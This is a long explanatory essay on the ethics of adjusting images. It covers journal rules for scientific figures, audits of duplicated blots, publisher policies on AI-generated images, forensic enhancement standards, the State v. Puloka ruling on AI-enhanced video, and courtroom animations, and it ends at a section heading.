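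Authors may not enhance, obscure, move, remove or introduce any specific feature in an image. Someone who deletes a faint extra band breaks this rule even if they are sure it is contamination, because another scientist might recognise it as a real and important form of the protein. The rule also forbids altering a real feature to make it easier to see. For example, some electron microscope images show tiny gold particles that mark where a protein is, and an author may not paint over them in solid black. An arrow would make the particles easy to find without changing the data.

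Authors may change brightness, contrast or colour balance only across the entire image, and only if the change doesn't erase or misrepresent anything in the original, including the background. A scan of a blot always has some grey, so a pure white background suggests that faint bands may have been removed along with the grey.

An author may cut unneeded lanes out of a gel image and join the rest, but has to mark the join with a line. Joins between pieces from different gels, exposures or microscope fields need a line too. Without one, readers would assume that two cells in one frame were neighbours on the slide. Even with a line, if an author puts bands from two gels side by side to compare amounts, the difference may come from the exposure. The author can fix this only by running the samples again on one gel. The same reasoning supports World Press Photo's rule that photographers may crop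 out a distraction but not paint over it.

Authors must also disclose nonlinear adjustments in the figure legend or methods section. They need to keep their original files, because the press asks for them when a figure's quality is too poor to screen and delays the manuscript if the authors cannot find them.

### The arithmetic of an adjustment

Give every pixel in a blot a number for its darkness, I, from 0 for blank membrane to 255 for solid black. (Photo editors usually count brightness, so their scale runs the other way.) A linear adjustment multiplies every value by the same number and adds another:

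I′ = aI + b

Raising a increases the contrast, and changing b makes everything darker or lighter by the same amount. Software records any result below 0 as 0 and any result above 255 as 255. A gamma adjustment, the most common nonlinear one, raises each value to a power:

I′ = 255(I/255)^g

The table shows what four treatments do to a faint band at 18 and two darker bands at 60 and 120.

| Adjustment | Band at 18 | Band at 60 | Band at 120 | Ratio of the two darker bands |
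|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 60 | 120 | 2 |
| Multiply by 1.5 | 27 | 90 | 180 | 2 |
| Subtract 20 | 0 | 40 | 100 | 2.5 |
| Gamma with g = 2 | 1 | 14 | 56 | 4 |

With g = 2, the band at 60 becomes 255 × (60/255)², or about 14, and the band at 120 becomes about 56, so a doubling now looks like a fourfold increase. In general, a ratio of r becomes r^g, because the factors of 255 cancel. The author has applied the same formula to every pixel and may have wanted only to make the figure clearer, but a reader who doesn't know about the gamma change will misjudge the size of the effect. The University of Arizona's *Digital Image Ethics* notes that many journals ask for disclosure of gamma changes because they are nonlinear.

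Subtracting 20 is a linear change, but it also changes the ratio, from 2 to 2.5. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by subtracting the background from each band. If the background is 10, the two bands are 50 and 110 above it, a ratio of 2.2. Subtracting 5 from every pixel doesn't change those differences, so the ratio stays the same. The gamma adjustment would still raise it to about 4.1. But most readers judge a published blot by eye, without subtracting the background.

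The faint band disappears into the background because its value falls below 0. If the paper claims that a protein is absent from those cells, the brightness adjustment has removed evidence against that claim. Too much contrast can also hide differences between dark bands. If the loading controls measure 100 and 200, readers can see that one lane held twice as much material. Multiplying both values by 2.6 pushes them past 255, so the bands look equally black and the loading looks even. These adjustments apply equally to the whole image, but they still break the journal's rule against erasing or misrepresenting information.

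A permitted change can mislead even when it pushes no value past either limit. For example, if the untreated and treated samples appear in separate panels, with darkest values of 60 and 120, clicking "auto contrast" on each panel stretches both to 255, multiplying the first by 4.25 and the second by 2.125. Each adjustment is linear and covers a whole image, but together they erase the twofold difference between the samples. *Reproducible image handling and analysis* therefore accepts contrast enhancement only if authors apply it equally to all conditions, say so in the paper, and don't measure intensity from the enhanced image.

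### How often published figures break the rules

For *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (2016), Bik, Casadevall and Fang examined 20,621 papers, published in 40 journals between 1995 and 2014, to find out how common bad figures were. They chose papers that contained the words "Western blot" but looked at every kind of photographic image in them, including micrographs and pictures of plants and animals. Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist, inspected all the papers by eye and, when something looked wrong, adjusted the colours in ordinary image-viewing software to see it better. Her two co-authors then checked each suspect figure independently, and the team counted a paper only if all three agreed.

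They found inappropriate duplication in 782 papers, or 3.8 per cent. In 230 of these, the same panel represented two different experiments. Reused beta-actin controls were among the most common examples. In another 356 papers, one copy was shifted, rotated or flipped. The remaining 196 contained images with copied parts, such as a band that appeared twice in one blot, or other signs of alteration. An honest author can easily insert the wrong file, so the first kind of duplication is weak evidence of intent. Rotating a copy usually takes a deliberate step, although an author might photograph overlapping areas of one slide and later confuse the pictures. The researchers judged that at least half of the problem papers showed signs of deliberate manipulation.

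The 3.8 per cent figure probably underestimates how common bad data is. The study did not check graphs or compare images across papers, and nobody knows how many duplicates Bik missed. The study also left out some breaches of the *Journal of Cell Biology*'s rules, such as unmarked splices and painted-over smudges.

Fewer than 2 per cent of the papers from 1995 to 2002 had duplicated images, compared with 3.6 per cent in 2003 and around 4 per cent or more in later years. Image-editing software may have contributed to the rise. Some of the increase may also be because duplicates were harder to spot in older papers, which had lower-resolution figures.

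The *Journal of Cell Biology* had the lowest rate, 0.3 per cent, while the *International Journal of Oncology* had the highest, 12.4 per cent. Bik and her colleagues take this as evidence that screening works. Screening probably does help, but the comparison is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. The team examined no more than 1,070 papers from any journal except *PLoS One*, so 0.3 per cent means three papers at most. Authors with doubtful figures may also have avoided a journal known to check, in which case screening would have protected the journal but sent some bad papers elsewhere.

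Later audits have mostly found higher rates. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* reports problems in 40 per cent of the papers it examined on subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain. It also cites audits that found problems in 6.1 per cent of papers in the journal *Molecular and Cellular Biology*, 16 per cent in *Toxicology Reports*, 19 per cent of animal studies of depression and more than 25 per cent of a sample from *Bioengineered*.

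The samples come from different fields and the auditors counted different things, so these numbers don't show that the problem grew tenfold in a decade. Definitions alone can change the result a great deal. An earlier study by Morten Oksvold found duplicated images in 24.2 per cent of 120 papers from three cancer journals. When Bik and colleagues screened 427 papers from the same journals, they found duplicated images in 6.8 per cent. Oksvold had counted many images that authors reused for the same experiment, a practice Bik's team did not necessarily consider wrong. But even the lowest figures imply thousands of unreliable papers, because the literature contains millions.

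### From a suspicious band to a retraction

Suppose a journal has accepted a paper, and a staff member notices that the bands in lanes three and seven have the same notch on the left side. Under Rockefeller University Press's procedure, the editors contact the authors and can ask for the original scan, which should show the whole membrane before anyone cropped or adjusted it. If the scan has two different bands, the author may have pasted the wrong piece into the figure and can remake it. Rossner estimated that roughly a fifth of accepted manuscripts had at least one figure that needed remaking, so most such queries end without any accusation.

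If the scan doesn't support the figure, the editors have to decide how much the paper's conclusions depend on it. According to the Royal Society of Biology's *Focus on*, the journal revokes acceptance when four editors agree that the manipulation calls those conclusions into question, and the editors do not investigate intent. This is sensible, because editors can compare two images but have no good way to find out who altered a file or why. They may contact the authors' university, which can interview people and examine laboratory computers.

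When someone spots the duplicate only after publication, the journal can publish a correction, issue a statement of concern or retract the paper. In 2015, *Infection and Immunity* corrected one paper and retracted another. The corrected paper, from 2013, used the same beta-actin panel for two experimental conditions. The retracted paper, a 2012 study of the parasite *Toxoplasma*, contained plots in which each dot represented a cell. Two plots for different conditions gave different percentages of cells but shared identical regions, which suggested that someone had altered them.

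Senior authors may know little about how their colleagues made a figure. Morris Birnbaum, a diabetes researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Chronicle of Higher Education that he had never thought to look for tampering in his laboratory's images, partly because he had trained when instruments recorded on film. After a case there, he began checking every image. Having more authors does not seem to help, since Bik and colleagues found no significant difference in the number of authors between papers with and without duplicated images.

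Scientists can face consequences for images they did not make. Marc Tessier-Lavigne stepped down as president of Stanford University in 2023 after an eight-month investigation into papers he had co-written. The Scientist's *Data Integrity in Scientific Research* reports that many of the irregularities involved western blots that appeared as the results of more than one experiment. The investigators did not find that he had manipulated the images himself.

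Most bad figures have less dramatic consequences. The haemorrhage audit also found that publishers rarely corrected the papers it had identified. In 2025 the American Society for Microbiology announced that it would use software called Imagetwin to look for duplicate images before publication, both within a manuscript and against published papers. In *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy*, the society argues that early screening greatly reduces the staff time spent on later corrections and retractions.

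All this checking depends heavily on forgers copying something. An image generator can draw as many bands as a forger wants, each with its own notches and smears, so a search for duplicates would find nothing. The society warns that paper mills, businesses that produce fraudulent papers for sale, already use generated figures. As such figures improve, journals will have to rely more on original files, and requesting them only when a figure is hard to screen will look too lenient.

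### What publishers allow from image generators

Publishers agree that authors may not present a generated image as data, but they disagree about drawings. The STM Association, a trade body for academic publishers, tried to give them a common vocabulary in its *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025). The document separates pictures that only illustrate, such as a scene of people farming in an ancient society, from visualisations of actual research data. It has a separate category for AI-made content that an author passes off as original data, which the association's 2023 guidelines recommend prohibiting. Generated images can still be legitimate data if the research is about image generators. The association leaves the rules on the other uses to individual publishers.

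Elsevier, one of the largest scientific publishers, revised its generative AI policy in August 2026. *Generative AI policies for journals* lets authors use AI to help make flow charts, timelines and schematic drawings if they name the tool in the caption. AI may also help produce a graph, but the graph must come directly from the data by a method that the authors report and others can repeat. Authors may not use AI to create or alter primary research images, such as micrographs, western blots, X-rays and photographs of patients. Elsevier explains in *Updated generative AI policies for journals* (Zhang, 2026) that a conceptual diagram "is not the same as an image that represents research evidence".

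Elsevier's ban includes using AI to adjust brightness, contrast or colour balance, though authors may make the same adjustments in established image software. This distinction makes sense because adjustments in ordinary software can be reproduced. For example, if an author multiplies every pixel by 1.5, anyone with the original file can get the same figure. If the author instead asks a generative model to make the blot "a little clearer", the model may redraw the whole image, and the author has no formula to report.

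Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, is stricter about drawings. *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* says that the publisher generally does not allow generative images, including scientific diagrams, cartoons and photo-illustrations, in its publications. The ban does not cover tables, flow charts and simple graphs. According to *AI guidance for our researchers and communities*, the publisher makes exceptions for images in work about AI and for images from tools built on scientific data that others can verify, as long as the source is legal and the authors label the result. Its newest framework, *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026), forbids "creating photorealistic images (deepfakes)" and fabricating data.

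The ban on generated drawings is only partly about honesty. Artnet News' *Scientific Journal ‘Nature’ Says No to Publishing A.I.-Generated Images and Videos* reported that when *Nature* announced its ban in June 2023, its editors raised questions of consent as well as verification and attribution. Enago's *Nature AI Guidelines* includes a passage from the publisher's rules that cites unresolved legal issues. If courts settled the copyright questions, that would greatly weaken the case for banning a labelled sketch of a cell but not the case against a generated micrograph.

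The *Science* journals have moved in the opposite direction, from a total ban to detailed rules. In January 2023 their editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, wrote that authors could not use any text, figures or graphics from AI tools. According to Manusights' *Science (AAAS) AI Policy*, the current rules let authors use AI to edit charts of their data if they declare it, but authors need the editors' permission to use it to make or edit a purely illustrative picture. *Science* is therefore more relaxed about AI in some pictures of data than in drawings. This makes sense because an editor can compare a chart with the numbers behind it, but a sketch of a cell has no dataset to check it against.

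Cell Press belongs to Elsevier and follows its general policy but adds its own rules for images, according to Manusights' *Cell AI policy*. BioRender, a maker of scientific illustration software, lists AI images as prohibited at *Cell*, so authors cannot assume that *Cell* would accept a diagram that another Elsevier journal allows. Taylor & Francis bars the use of generative AI to create or manipulate any figure, including charts, data tables and formulas. Its definition of manipulation closely follows the *Journal of Cell Biology*'s list of changes authors may not make to a feature in an image. The *Journal of Cell Biology* has no separate ban on generated images, but it requires authors to document AI-generated content in the methods section and applies its ordinary image rules to the result.

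### The rat in *Frontiers*

A February 2024 case shows why some editors distrust generated drawings even when authors disclose them. *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology* published a review article on the stem cells that produce sperm. One figure showed a rat sitting upright with genitals larger than the rest of its body, and labels such as "testtomcels" and "dissilced". Other figures, meant to show a cell signalling pathway, were just as garbled. The authors had disclosed that they made the pictures with Midjourney, a commercial image generator. Readers shared the rat figure widely on social media, and the journal retracted the article three days after publishing it.

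The rat drawing failed because an anatomical diagram makes a claim about how organs are arranged and what they are called, and this claim was false. Nobody thought that a camera had captured the image, and the authors had named the tool, so they met the requirement that most policies place first. Naming the tool explained the errors' source but did not correct them. Frontiers said that a reviewer had raised concerns about the figures and that the authors had not responded, so the journal had a warning and published anyway.

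A plausible diagram with a mistake in it is more dangerous than an absurd rat, because the mistake is harder to notice. A generator could draw a tidy signalling pathway with every word spelled correctly but one arrow pointing the wrong way, so that a protein appeared to switch on a process it actually blocks. A student might learn it from the figure and never read the paragraph that contradicted it. Human illustrators make such mistakes too, but they usually work from a sketch or description by someone who knows the pathway. Elsevier's policy makes authors responsible for checking that the concepts in every image are accurate. That seems better than a ban, provided that reviewers check the drawings as carefully as the data.

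### Honest uses that a ban can catch

Researchers who use AI to recover a signal from noisy data have good reason to object to broad bans. Biologists who film living cells have to keep the light low because bright light damages the cells, so their images are grainy. A neural network trained on pairs of dim and bright images can clean them up, which can let a laboratory watch a cell for hours when brighter light would have harmed it in minutes. A rule against altering images with AI, read literally, would forbid this cleanup. The guidance is often too vague to settle such cases. In Dementia Researcher's *Three tips to avoid AI image mistakes in science*, Mann, a researcher who studies publishers' AI policies, complains that it is rarely specific. Mann says people tend to think of art and illustrations, although scientific graphics also include schematics, data plots and images that serve as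 evidence.

Elsevier's ban doesn't cover AI used in research methods. A laboratory may use AI-assisted imaging to collect or interpret data if the methods section describes the process reproducibly and gives the name and version of the tool. The same program on the same picture may therefore be acceptable as part of the experiment but unacceptable as a way of tidying the figure afterwards. The distinction matters because readers who know that the measurements come from images with the noise removed can take that into account, whereas if an author removes noise afterwards to improve the figure's appearance, readers see a cleaner picture than the one behind the results. Springer Nature asks authors to disclose non-generative enhancement in the caption, so that editors can judge each case.

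The exception still leaves a gap, because a reproducible method can be inaccurate. A laboratory's network can invent detail, just as photographers' noise reducers can. It might turn a smudge at 18 into a crisp band every time, and another laboratory running the same software on the same file would reproduce the mistake. To test for this, the researchers could photograph some of their samples in both dim and bright light, clean up only the dim pictures, and count the features that appear or vanish compared with the bright ones. Elsevier's policy requires authors to name the software but not to report such a test. A journal that accepts cleaned-up images as data should ask for both the test results and the uncleaned files.

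## Enhancing forensic images without adding to them

A scientist can rerun a gel to get a better picture, but a forensic examiner has to work with the existing images of a robbery, often heavily compressed footage from a cheap surveillance camera. Examiners therefore change images more freely than photographers or scientists do. They may sharpen, stretch or recolour a picture until it no longer looks like the scene, as long as they keep the original and can account for every change.

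Two American groups of practitioners wrote guidelines based on this approach. The Scientific Working Group on Imaging Technology (SWGIT) advised police photographers and image examiners until it stopped work in 2015. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE) has since updated some of SWGIT's documents. The guidelines are not law, but expert witnesses rely on them in court.

### The original, the hash and the log

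SWGDE's 2016 *Image Processing Guidelines* accept any change to an image if the examiner preserves the original and works on a copy, documents the steps, presents the result as a processed image, and follows the technical advice in the guidelines. The notes must let someone with comparable training understand the steps and extract comparable information from the image.

These conditions permit edits that news photographers are forbidden to make. For example, an examiner may use a filter to remove the repeating weave of a patterned cloth so that the ridges of a fingerprint on it stand out. The weave was in the scene, so the Associated Press's standards would treat removing it as altering content. In a forensic report, the edit misleads nobody, because the examiner says what the filter did and the other side can ask for the original. However, SWGDE warns that overusing such a filter can remove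 relevant detail along with the pattern.

The method depends on everyone starting from the same file. SWGDE's *Best Practices for Digital Forensic Video Analysis* tells analysts to compute hashes of the original evidence and the working copy, and to check that they match. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from all the data in a file. SHA-256, a common method, always produces 64 characters, regardless of the file's size.

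Cryptographers designed SHA-256 to turn a file into a string of 64 characters that changes completely if even one pixel changes. Finding a second file with the same string should be practically impossible. Adding up the pixel values would not detect every change, because a forger could lower one pixel by 10 and raise another by 10 without changing the total. If the police hash a shop's video with SHA-256 on Monday and a defence expert gets the same 64 characters a year later, the two have the same video.

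The match does not show that the video was genuine on Monday. A generated picture of a flooded bridge would also match its hash if nobody had altered the file since it was hashed. SWGDE's *Guidelines for Forensic Image Analysis* therefore distinguish integrity, which means that the data have not changed since they were acquired, from authenticity. A processed copy will also have a different hash from the original, because the examiner has changed it, so only the log connects the two.

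The log has to give the order of the steps as well as the settings. If a pixel has a brightness of 10, adding 20 and then multiplying by 1.5 gives 45, but multiplying first gives 35. SWGDE recommends correcting problems with the file first, such as a wrong aspect ratio, then problems with the camera, such as poor focus, and only then working on details in the area of interest.

One weakness in this system is that the image analysis guidelines do not require examiners to document exploratory attempts that they leave out of the final workflow. An examiner could try twenty treatments of a blurred number plate, keep the one that seems to show the suspect's number, and hand over an accurate log of that one alone. SWGDE partly guards against this by asking for a second examiner who does not know the first one's result, but this does not undo the selection if the second examiner starts from the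 chosen picture. A short note of the failed attempts would help the opposing side more.

### Recovering detail and guessing it

Some processing recovers information that a viewer cannot see in the original. Suppose a parked van appears in 16 frames of a video, and electronic noise raises or lowers the brightness of each pixel by about 8. If the examiner averages the frames, the typical error falls to about 2, because averaging reduces independent random errors by the square root of the number of frames. The extra clarity comes from light that the camera recorded in the other frames. This works only if the van and the camera stayed still, and heavy compression can spoil it by copying the same noise from frame to frame.

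An examiner can also undo a blur whose cause is known. If the camera moved during the exposure, for example, each recorded value might be the average of two neighbouring points. Three points across a stripe, with values of 0, 200 and 0, would then be recorded as 100 and 100, which hides the stripe. If the examiner knows that the first point was 0, the second must have been 200 and the third 0.

Noise soon limits the method. If noise changes the first recorded value to 104, the second point comes out as 208 and the third as −8, an impossible brightness, and the errors continue along the row. SWGDE's processing guidelines add that an examiner has to describe the blur accurately, and that nobody can replace information that is totally lost.

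Enlarging a single picture raises that last problem. Suppose a low-resolution camera records four points on a number plate as one pixel, with a value of 100, the average of the four. The points may have been 100, 100, 100 and 100, a plain grey, or 0, 200, 0 and 200, a pattern of sharp stripes. More than 8.7 million combinations of four whole numbers from 0 to 255 average exactly 100, and the file contains nothing to show which of them produced the pixel.

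Standard enlarging software deals with this by interpolation, calculating each new pixel from recorded neighbours with a fixed formula. SWGDE's *Fundamentals of Resizing Imagery and Considerations for Legal Proceedings* (2022) describes three common methods. Nearest neighbour copies the closest recorded pixel, so two pixels with values of 100 and 200 become 100, 100, 200, 200. Bilinear interpolation blends the four closest pixels, giving nearer ones more weight, which along a single row would give 100, 125, 175, 200. Bicubic interpolation uses sixteen neighbours and gives smoother results.

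Each method of enlarging an image distorts it differently. Nearest neighbour can make a round tyre look square, while bilinear interpolation blurs edges and may leave a faint halo around them. SWGDE generally prefers nearest neighbour for measurements and for small objects, such as a weapon in someone's hand, because viewers can see from the blocks how little the camera recorded. SWGDE also says the belief that enlarging adds detail is a misconception.

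Courts have sometimes distrusted even these methods. At Kyle Rittenhouse's 2021 trial in Wisconsin, prosecutors wanted to enlarge a picture by pinching an iPad screen. The defence objected, and the judge ruled that the prosecution had to explain how the enlargement worked first. In *Rodd v. Raritan Radiologic Associates* (2004), also among SWGDE's examples, a court found that magnified copies of medical films distorted the films' content. Experts on both sides had trouble reading the copies.

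Forensic Focus' *Image Enhancement Is an Essential Part of Forensic Video Analysis* replies that interpolation is everywhere, since any screen whose resolution differs from the picture's has to estimate pixels. That is a good argument against banning interpolation, but the judge's demand for an explanation was still reasonable. Examiners can meet it by following SWGDE's advice to prepare enlargements in advance at a known magnification and bring the original to court as well.

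A generative model fills in the missing pixels differently. During training it has seen many sharp pictures alongside degraded versions of them, and it produces a sharp picture that would be likely, given the blurred one. Write b for the blurred picture and s for a possible sharp one. By Bayes' rule,

P(s | b) ∝ P(b | s) × P(s)

The first term on the right measures how well the sharp picture explains the recording. The second measures how common such pictures are, which the model can learn only from its training data. Now suppose that a character on the plate could be an 8 or a B, and that both would blur to exactly the same grey smudge. The first term is then equal for both, so it cancels when they are compared:

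P(8 | b) / P(B | b) = P(8) / P(B)

If 8s were three times as common as Bs in the training pictures, a model that samples accurately will draw an 8 three times out of four, whichever character was on this van. Shrinking the result and comparing it with the recording does not expose the error, because either character would match.

A smudged character usually looks slightly more like one letter or digit than any other, and a well-trained model can use that resemblance better than a person can. Its best guess may often be right, but the model draws it as a crisp 8, as sharp as the characters the camera did record. Interpolation doesn't recover the character either, but it leaves a smudge, which a juror can see proves little.

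An enhanced picture can also reinforce jurors' assumptions. Suppose people standing in a certain posture at night usually hold guns in a model's training pictures. The model may then turn a dark patch in a man's hand into a gun. Jurors who already think that men in such situations tend to be armed will take the picture as confirmation, even though the gun came from the same generalisation. A witness who told the jury that men who stand like that usually have guns would face an immediate objection.

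### SWGDE on AI enhancement

SWGDE has no detailed policy on generative enhancement. In August 2026, none of the titles on its list of published documents was specifically about it. SWGDE's *Legal and Scientific Support Related to the Admissibility of Image Examinations* (2025) defines enhancement as any deliberate alteration meant to improve an image's appearance, and refers readers to the 2016 guidelines for details. That definition covers both brightening a shadow and generating a new face.

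The most direct statement on machine-learning methods is a short passage in the resizing document. It notes that they are common in media production and, without banning them, tells practitioners to use them cautiously because it can be hard to identify what the software did and to repeat it accurately.

A stronger objection to generative enhancement than poor reproducibility is that it adds data from outside the original image. Elsewhere in the same document, SWGDE explains that interpolation only combines the values of recorded pixels, so the enlarged picture contains no outside data. A developer could make a generative model's results reproducible by freezing one version of the model and recording the random noise it started from. The results would still contain outside data and, like those of a laboratory's noise remover, could be repeatable but wrong.

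### State v. Puloka

In March 2024, a court in Washington State had to decide whether a jury could see an AI-enhanced video. Prosecutors had charged Joshua Puloka with three counts of murder over a 2021 shooting, and a bystander had filmed about ten seconds of it on an iPhone. According to Casebriefs' *State v. Puloka*, Puloka claimed that the video would show him trying to calm the situation before he shot in self-defence. The original was already in evidence, as Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* notes, but it was blurred and low in resolution. The defence wanted to show the jury the enhanced version as well.

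Brian Racherbaeumer, a videographer and filmmaker who had worked with video since 1993, made that version. He used an AI tool from Topaz Labs to sharpen the footage and smooth the blocky edges, then processed it further in Adobe Premiere Pro. He testified that he had no forensic training and did not know what videos the developers had used to train the models or whether the models were generative. He agreed that the algorithms were opaque and proprietary, and could not say whether forensic video analysts used the tool.

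The prosecution called Grant Fredericks, a certified forensic video analyst who had testified about 300 times in ten years, roughly half for the defence. Fredericks said Topaz had added about sixteen times the number of pixels in the original frames, using a method no forensic video expert had reviewed. Objects in the enhanced version had not kept their original shapes and colours.

The sixteenfold increase in pixels is the weakest part of Fredericks's testimony. Any software that makes a frame four times as wide and four times as tall multiplies its pixels by sixteen, including bicubic enlargement, which Fredericks accepted. His complaint about shapes and colours matters much more, because someone could check it by comparing the two videos.

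He also objected that the tool had destroyed information. Compressed video stores some frames complete and builds the others partly from frames before or after them. An analyst who wants to know whether an object was in someone's hand at a particular moment must check whether the pixels showing it were new in that frame or copied from another. Analysts can check this in the original file, but Fredericks testified that they could not in the enhanced video, because the software had redrawn every frame and removed the traces of compression.

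The judge, Leroy McCullough, applied the *Frye* test, named after a 1923 federal appeals court decision. Under this test, a court admits evidence from a new scientific method only if the relevant scientific community generally accepts the method. The defence had to show this because it was offering the video. Topaz's software is popular with filmmakers, but Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* reports that the software's commercial success did not persuade the judge. He held that the relevant community was forensic video analysts, who had not accepted the software.

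The judge's choice was right, even though it could help forensic analysts, who have their own tools and habits to defend, keep out competitors. Filmmakers accept a tool if the picture looks good and pleases the audience, and nobody in a cinema is harmed if a sleeve changes shape. A court therefore can't use filmmakers' acceptance to judge whether a sleeve in the enhanced video has the shape it had on the night.

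McCullough excluded the enhanced video. In passages that Gizmodo quotes, he wrote that the tool used "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown", and that admitting the video could lead to a time-consuming trial within a trial. He also feared "a muddling of eyewitness testimony". The ruling hurt the defence less than it might have, because the jury could still watch the original video and, Casebriefs records, a second defence expert could base his testimony on it.

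### What the ruling leaves open

A trial court's decision does not bind other courts, and this one depended on the witnesses who testified. A defendant would have a stronger case with testimony from one of the tool's engineers and published tests of its accuracy than with an expert who did not know how the software worked. Newman (2024), in *Court Excludes AI-Enhanced Videos from Trial Evidence*, reports that leaders of the American Bar Association's Litigation Section supported the decision but expected courts to accept similar technology eventually. In December 2025, Criminal Legal News' *When AI Invents the Pixels* still treated *Puloka* as the landmark ruling.

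Federal courts and most states have replaced *Frye* with the more flexible *Daubert* standard, under which general acceptance is only one consideration. SWGDE's admissibility document lists the others: whether anyone has tested the method or can test it, whether it has been peer reviewed, whether it has a known error rate, and whether standards control its use. The enhanced video in *Puloka* would probably have failed under *Daubert* too, since the defence's own witness could not say how the tool worked. Rule-makers have also proposed federal rules on machine output.

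A developer could better establish the tool's error rate by degrading sharp videos, enhancing them and comparing the results with the originals, much as a laboratory might test its noise remover. But if the model were right 98 per cent of the time overall and only 60 per cent of the time on dark objects a few pixels wide, the overall figure would mislead a jury that had to decide about such an object. A court should ask for the error rate on the kind of detail in dispute, in footage like that in the case.

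### The same error outside court

Most people who use these tools never face a hearing. On 3 November 2026, Olivia Reingold, a reporter for the American news outlet *The Free Press*, attended Abdul El-Sayed's election night event in Michigan, where he won a Senate seat. She posted a picture of a woman's shoes and handbag on X and listed the luxury brands she had seen there. *Journalist Admits She Used AI to Edit Photo Smearing Democrat Voters* (Landymore, 2026) reports that readers noticed a suspicious gloss and that detection tools found watermark data from an OpenAI model. *Vanity Fair* pointed out that the bag did not match any that Chanel had sold, and that the shoe straps had rows of holes that the real Valentino style lacks.

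Reingold then said she had used ChatGPT to "brighten and sharpen" the picture. The A.V. Club's *Free Press journalist unashamedly admits she "sharpened" anti-El-Sayed photo with ChatGPT* prints in full a reply in which she insisted that the woman was real and really wore those items, and concluded that "the observation holds."

People identify a designer bag by its stitching, clasp and proportions, and the model redrew those details, so the picture could no longer support her claim. She may be right about the woman, but readers had only her word for it. She had asked for a tonal adjustment and some sharpening, which an ordinary photo editor could have done without inventing anything, but the model changed the content of the image.

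Police in Westbrook, Maine, made a similar mistake in 2025 with a photograph of drugs they had seized. An officer used an image editor to add the department's patch, not to make the evidence clearer, but the software also altered the packaging. Anyone who checked only the patch would have missed the change. The department posted the image, at first insisted that it was genuine, and later apologised.

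In January 2026, after federal agents shot and killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, someone used AI to sharpen a grainy still from a bystander's video. The result spread widely online, and a senator displayed it on the Senate floor, even though one of the agents in it had no head. A smaller error, such as a slightly different object in someone's hand, would have been far harder to notice and could have changed what people believed about whether the shooting was justified.

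In all three cases somebody had the original and could have published it instead. In *AI Enhancement Isn’t Assistance—It’s Reconstruction, And That Changes Everything*, anlen and Cizek call what the software does "reconstruction". That is more honest than "enhancement" but still generous, because nobody could name a source for the holes in the shoe straps, the way an engineer who reconstructs a flood can name the source of the waterline.

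### Enhancement as an investigative lead

Generative enhancement is easiest to justify in police work that never reaches a jury. Detectives routinely follow up anonymous tips and half-remembered descriptions, and a lead doesn't need to be admissible. If a model's guess at a blurred face or number plate is right one time in five, it may still be worth checking when they have no other leads.

The temptation to use a generative tool is greatest when police process footage strictly for leads, such as to make pictures for wanted posters. SWGDE's guidelines offer few rules for this work. The video analysis document does not cover it, but does say that a lead should not be the only basis for a charging decision or go to court by itself.

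NIST, the US government's standards agency, partly fills the gap for facial recognition with *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing* (2026). In a typical search, software compares a face from a surveillance video with a database of mugshots and returns a list of candidates, each with a similarity score. If an investigator first runs a poor image through a generative tool, the list may include the right person when it otherwise would not have.

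Enhancing an image with a generative tool can also remove the right person from facial recognition results. In one of NIST's examples, a search with the original surveillance image returned the correct mugshot, though with a low score. After a generative tool had enlarged and sharpened the image, the search no longer returned that mugshot. The tool had changed the shape of the mouth and added colour and detail around the eyes. One example cannot show how often this happens, and NIST says it knows of no research on how widely investigators use such tools with facial recognition.

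The opposite error is worse for the public. The model may draw a face that closely resembles an innocent person in the database, who then gets a high match score. NIST warns that the training data can affect the apparent age and racial features of the generated face, so this risk may be greater for some groups than others.

NIST advises extreme caution and tells investigators to compare any candidate with the original image, never with the generated one. This is a good rule, but it may not protect an innocent candidate when the original is very poor, which is when investigators are most likely to use the tool. Such an image may be compatible with hundreds of faces, so a detective may find nothing in it that rules the candidate out and count that as a match. If the original is too blurred to exclude people, police should need separate evidence connecting the candidate to the crime before they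 treat him as a suspect.

Number plates are a safer use, because police can easily check a wrong guess. If a smudge could be an 8 or a B, an officer can look up both registrations and may find that one belongs to a blue van and the other to a motorcycle. If the picture shows a van, the officer can rule out the motorcycle without visiting its owner. But a sharpened picture is a poor form of output for this purpose, since it shows only one possible plate. A software-generated list of every plate consistent with the blur, with a probability for each, would give the officer more to work with and couldn't be mistaken for a photograph.

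## How reconstructions and illustrations are kept apart from records

A sharpened image of a number plate misleads people because a guess looks like a recording. But lawyers, journalists and film makers often have good reason to show a guess, for example when no camera caught an event or when an expert's account is hard to follow in words. They can do this honestly if viewers know they are looking at somebody's version of what happened and can find out what supports it.

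### Animations and simulations in court

Suppose a van left 20 metres of skid marks on the bridge before it stopped, and nobody filmed it. An engineer can estimate the van's speed at the start of the skid from the length of the marks (d), the acceleration due to gravity (g) and the friction between the tyres and the road (μ):

v = √(2μgd)

On a dry road μ might be 0.7, which gives 16.6 metres per second, or about 60 kilometres an hour. If the road was wet and μ was only 0.4, the same marks give about 45 kilometres an hour.

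A simulation is a program that makes calculations, usually a great many, and draws the result. An animation starts from a conclusion that a witness has already reached. If an engineer has decided that a van was doing 60, an animator can draw it at that speed, using the computer only as a drawing tool.

The difference affects what the other side can challenge. A lawyer can challenge an animation by questioning the engineer. To challenge the simulation, the lawyer may also need to examine the program's formulas and ask who entered the value 0.7. In *Commonwealth v. Serge* (2006), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that an animation does not have to pass the *Frye* test of general acceptance, which the enhanced video failed in *State v. Puloka*. The expert opinion behind the animation does have to pass it. The court left simulations for another case.

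An AI-generated video would fit neither description. If a lawyer typed the engineer's opinion into a video generator, it would also have to fill in details such as whether the brake lights came on and which way the driver was looking. The engineer could reject a video that contradicted her opinion, but she could not vouch for details she has no opinion about. The other side could not check those details against a formula, as it could with a simulation.

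### Commonwealth v. Serge

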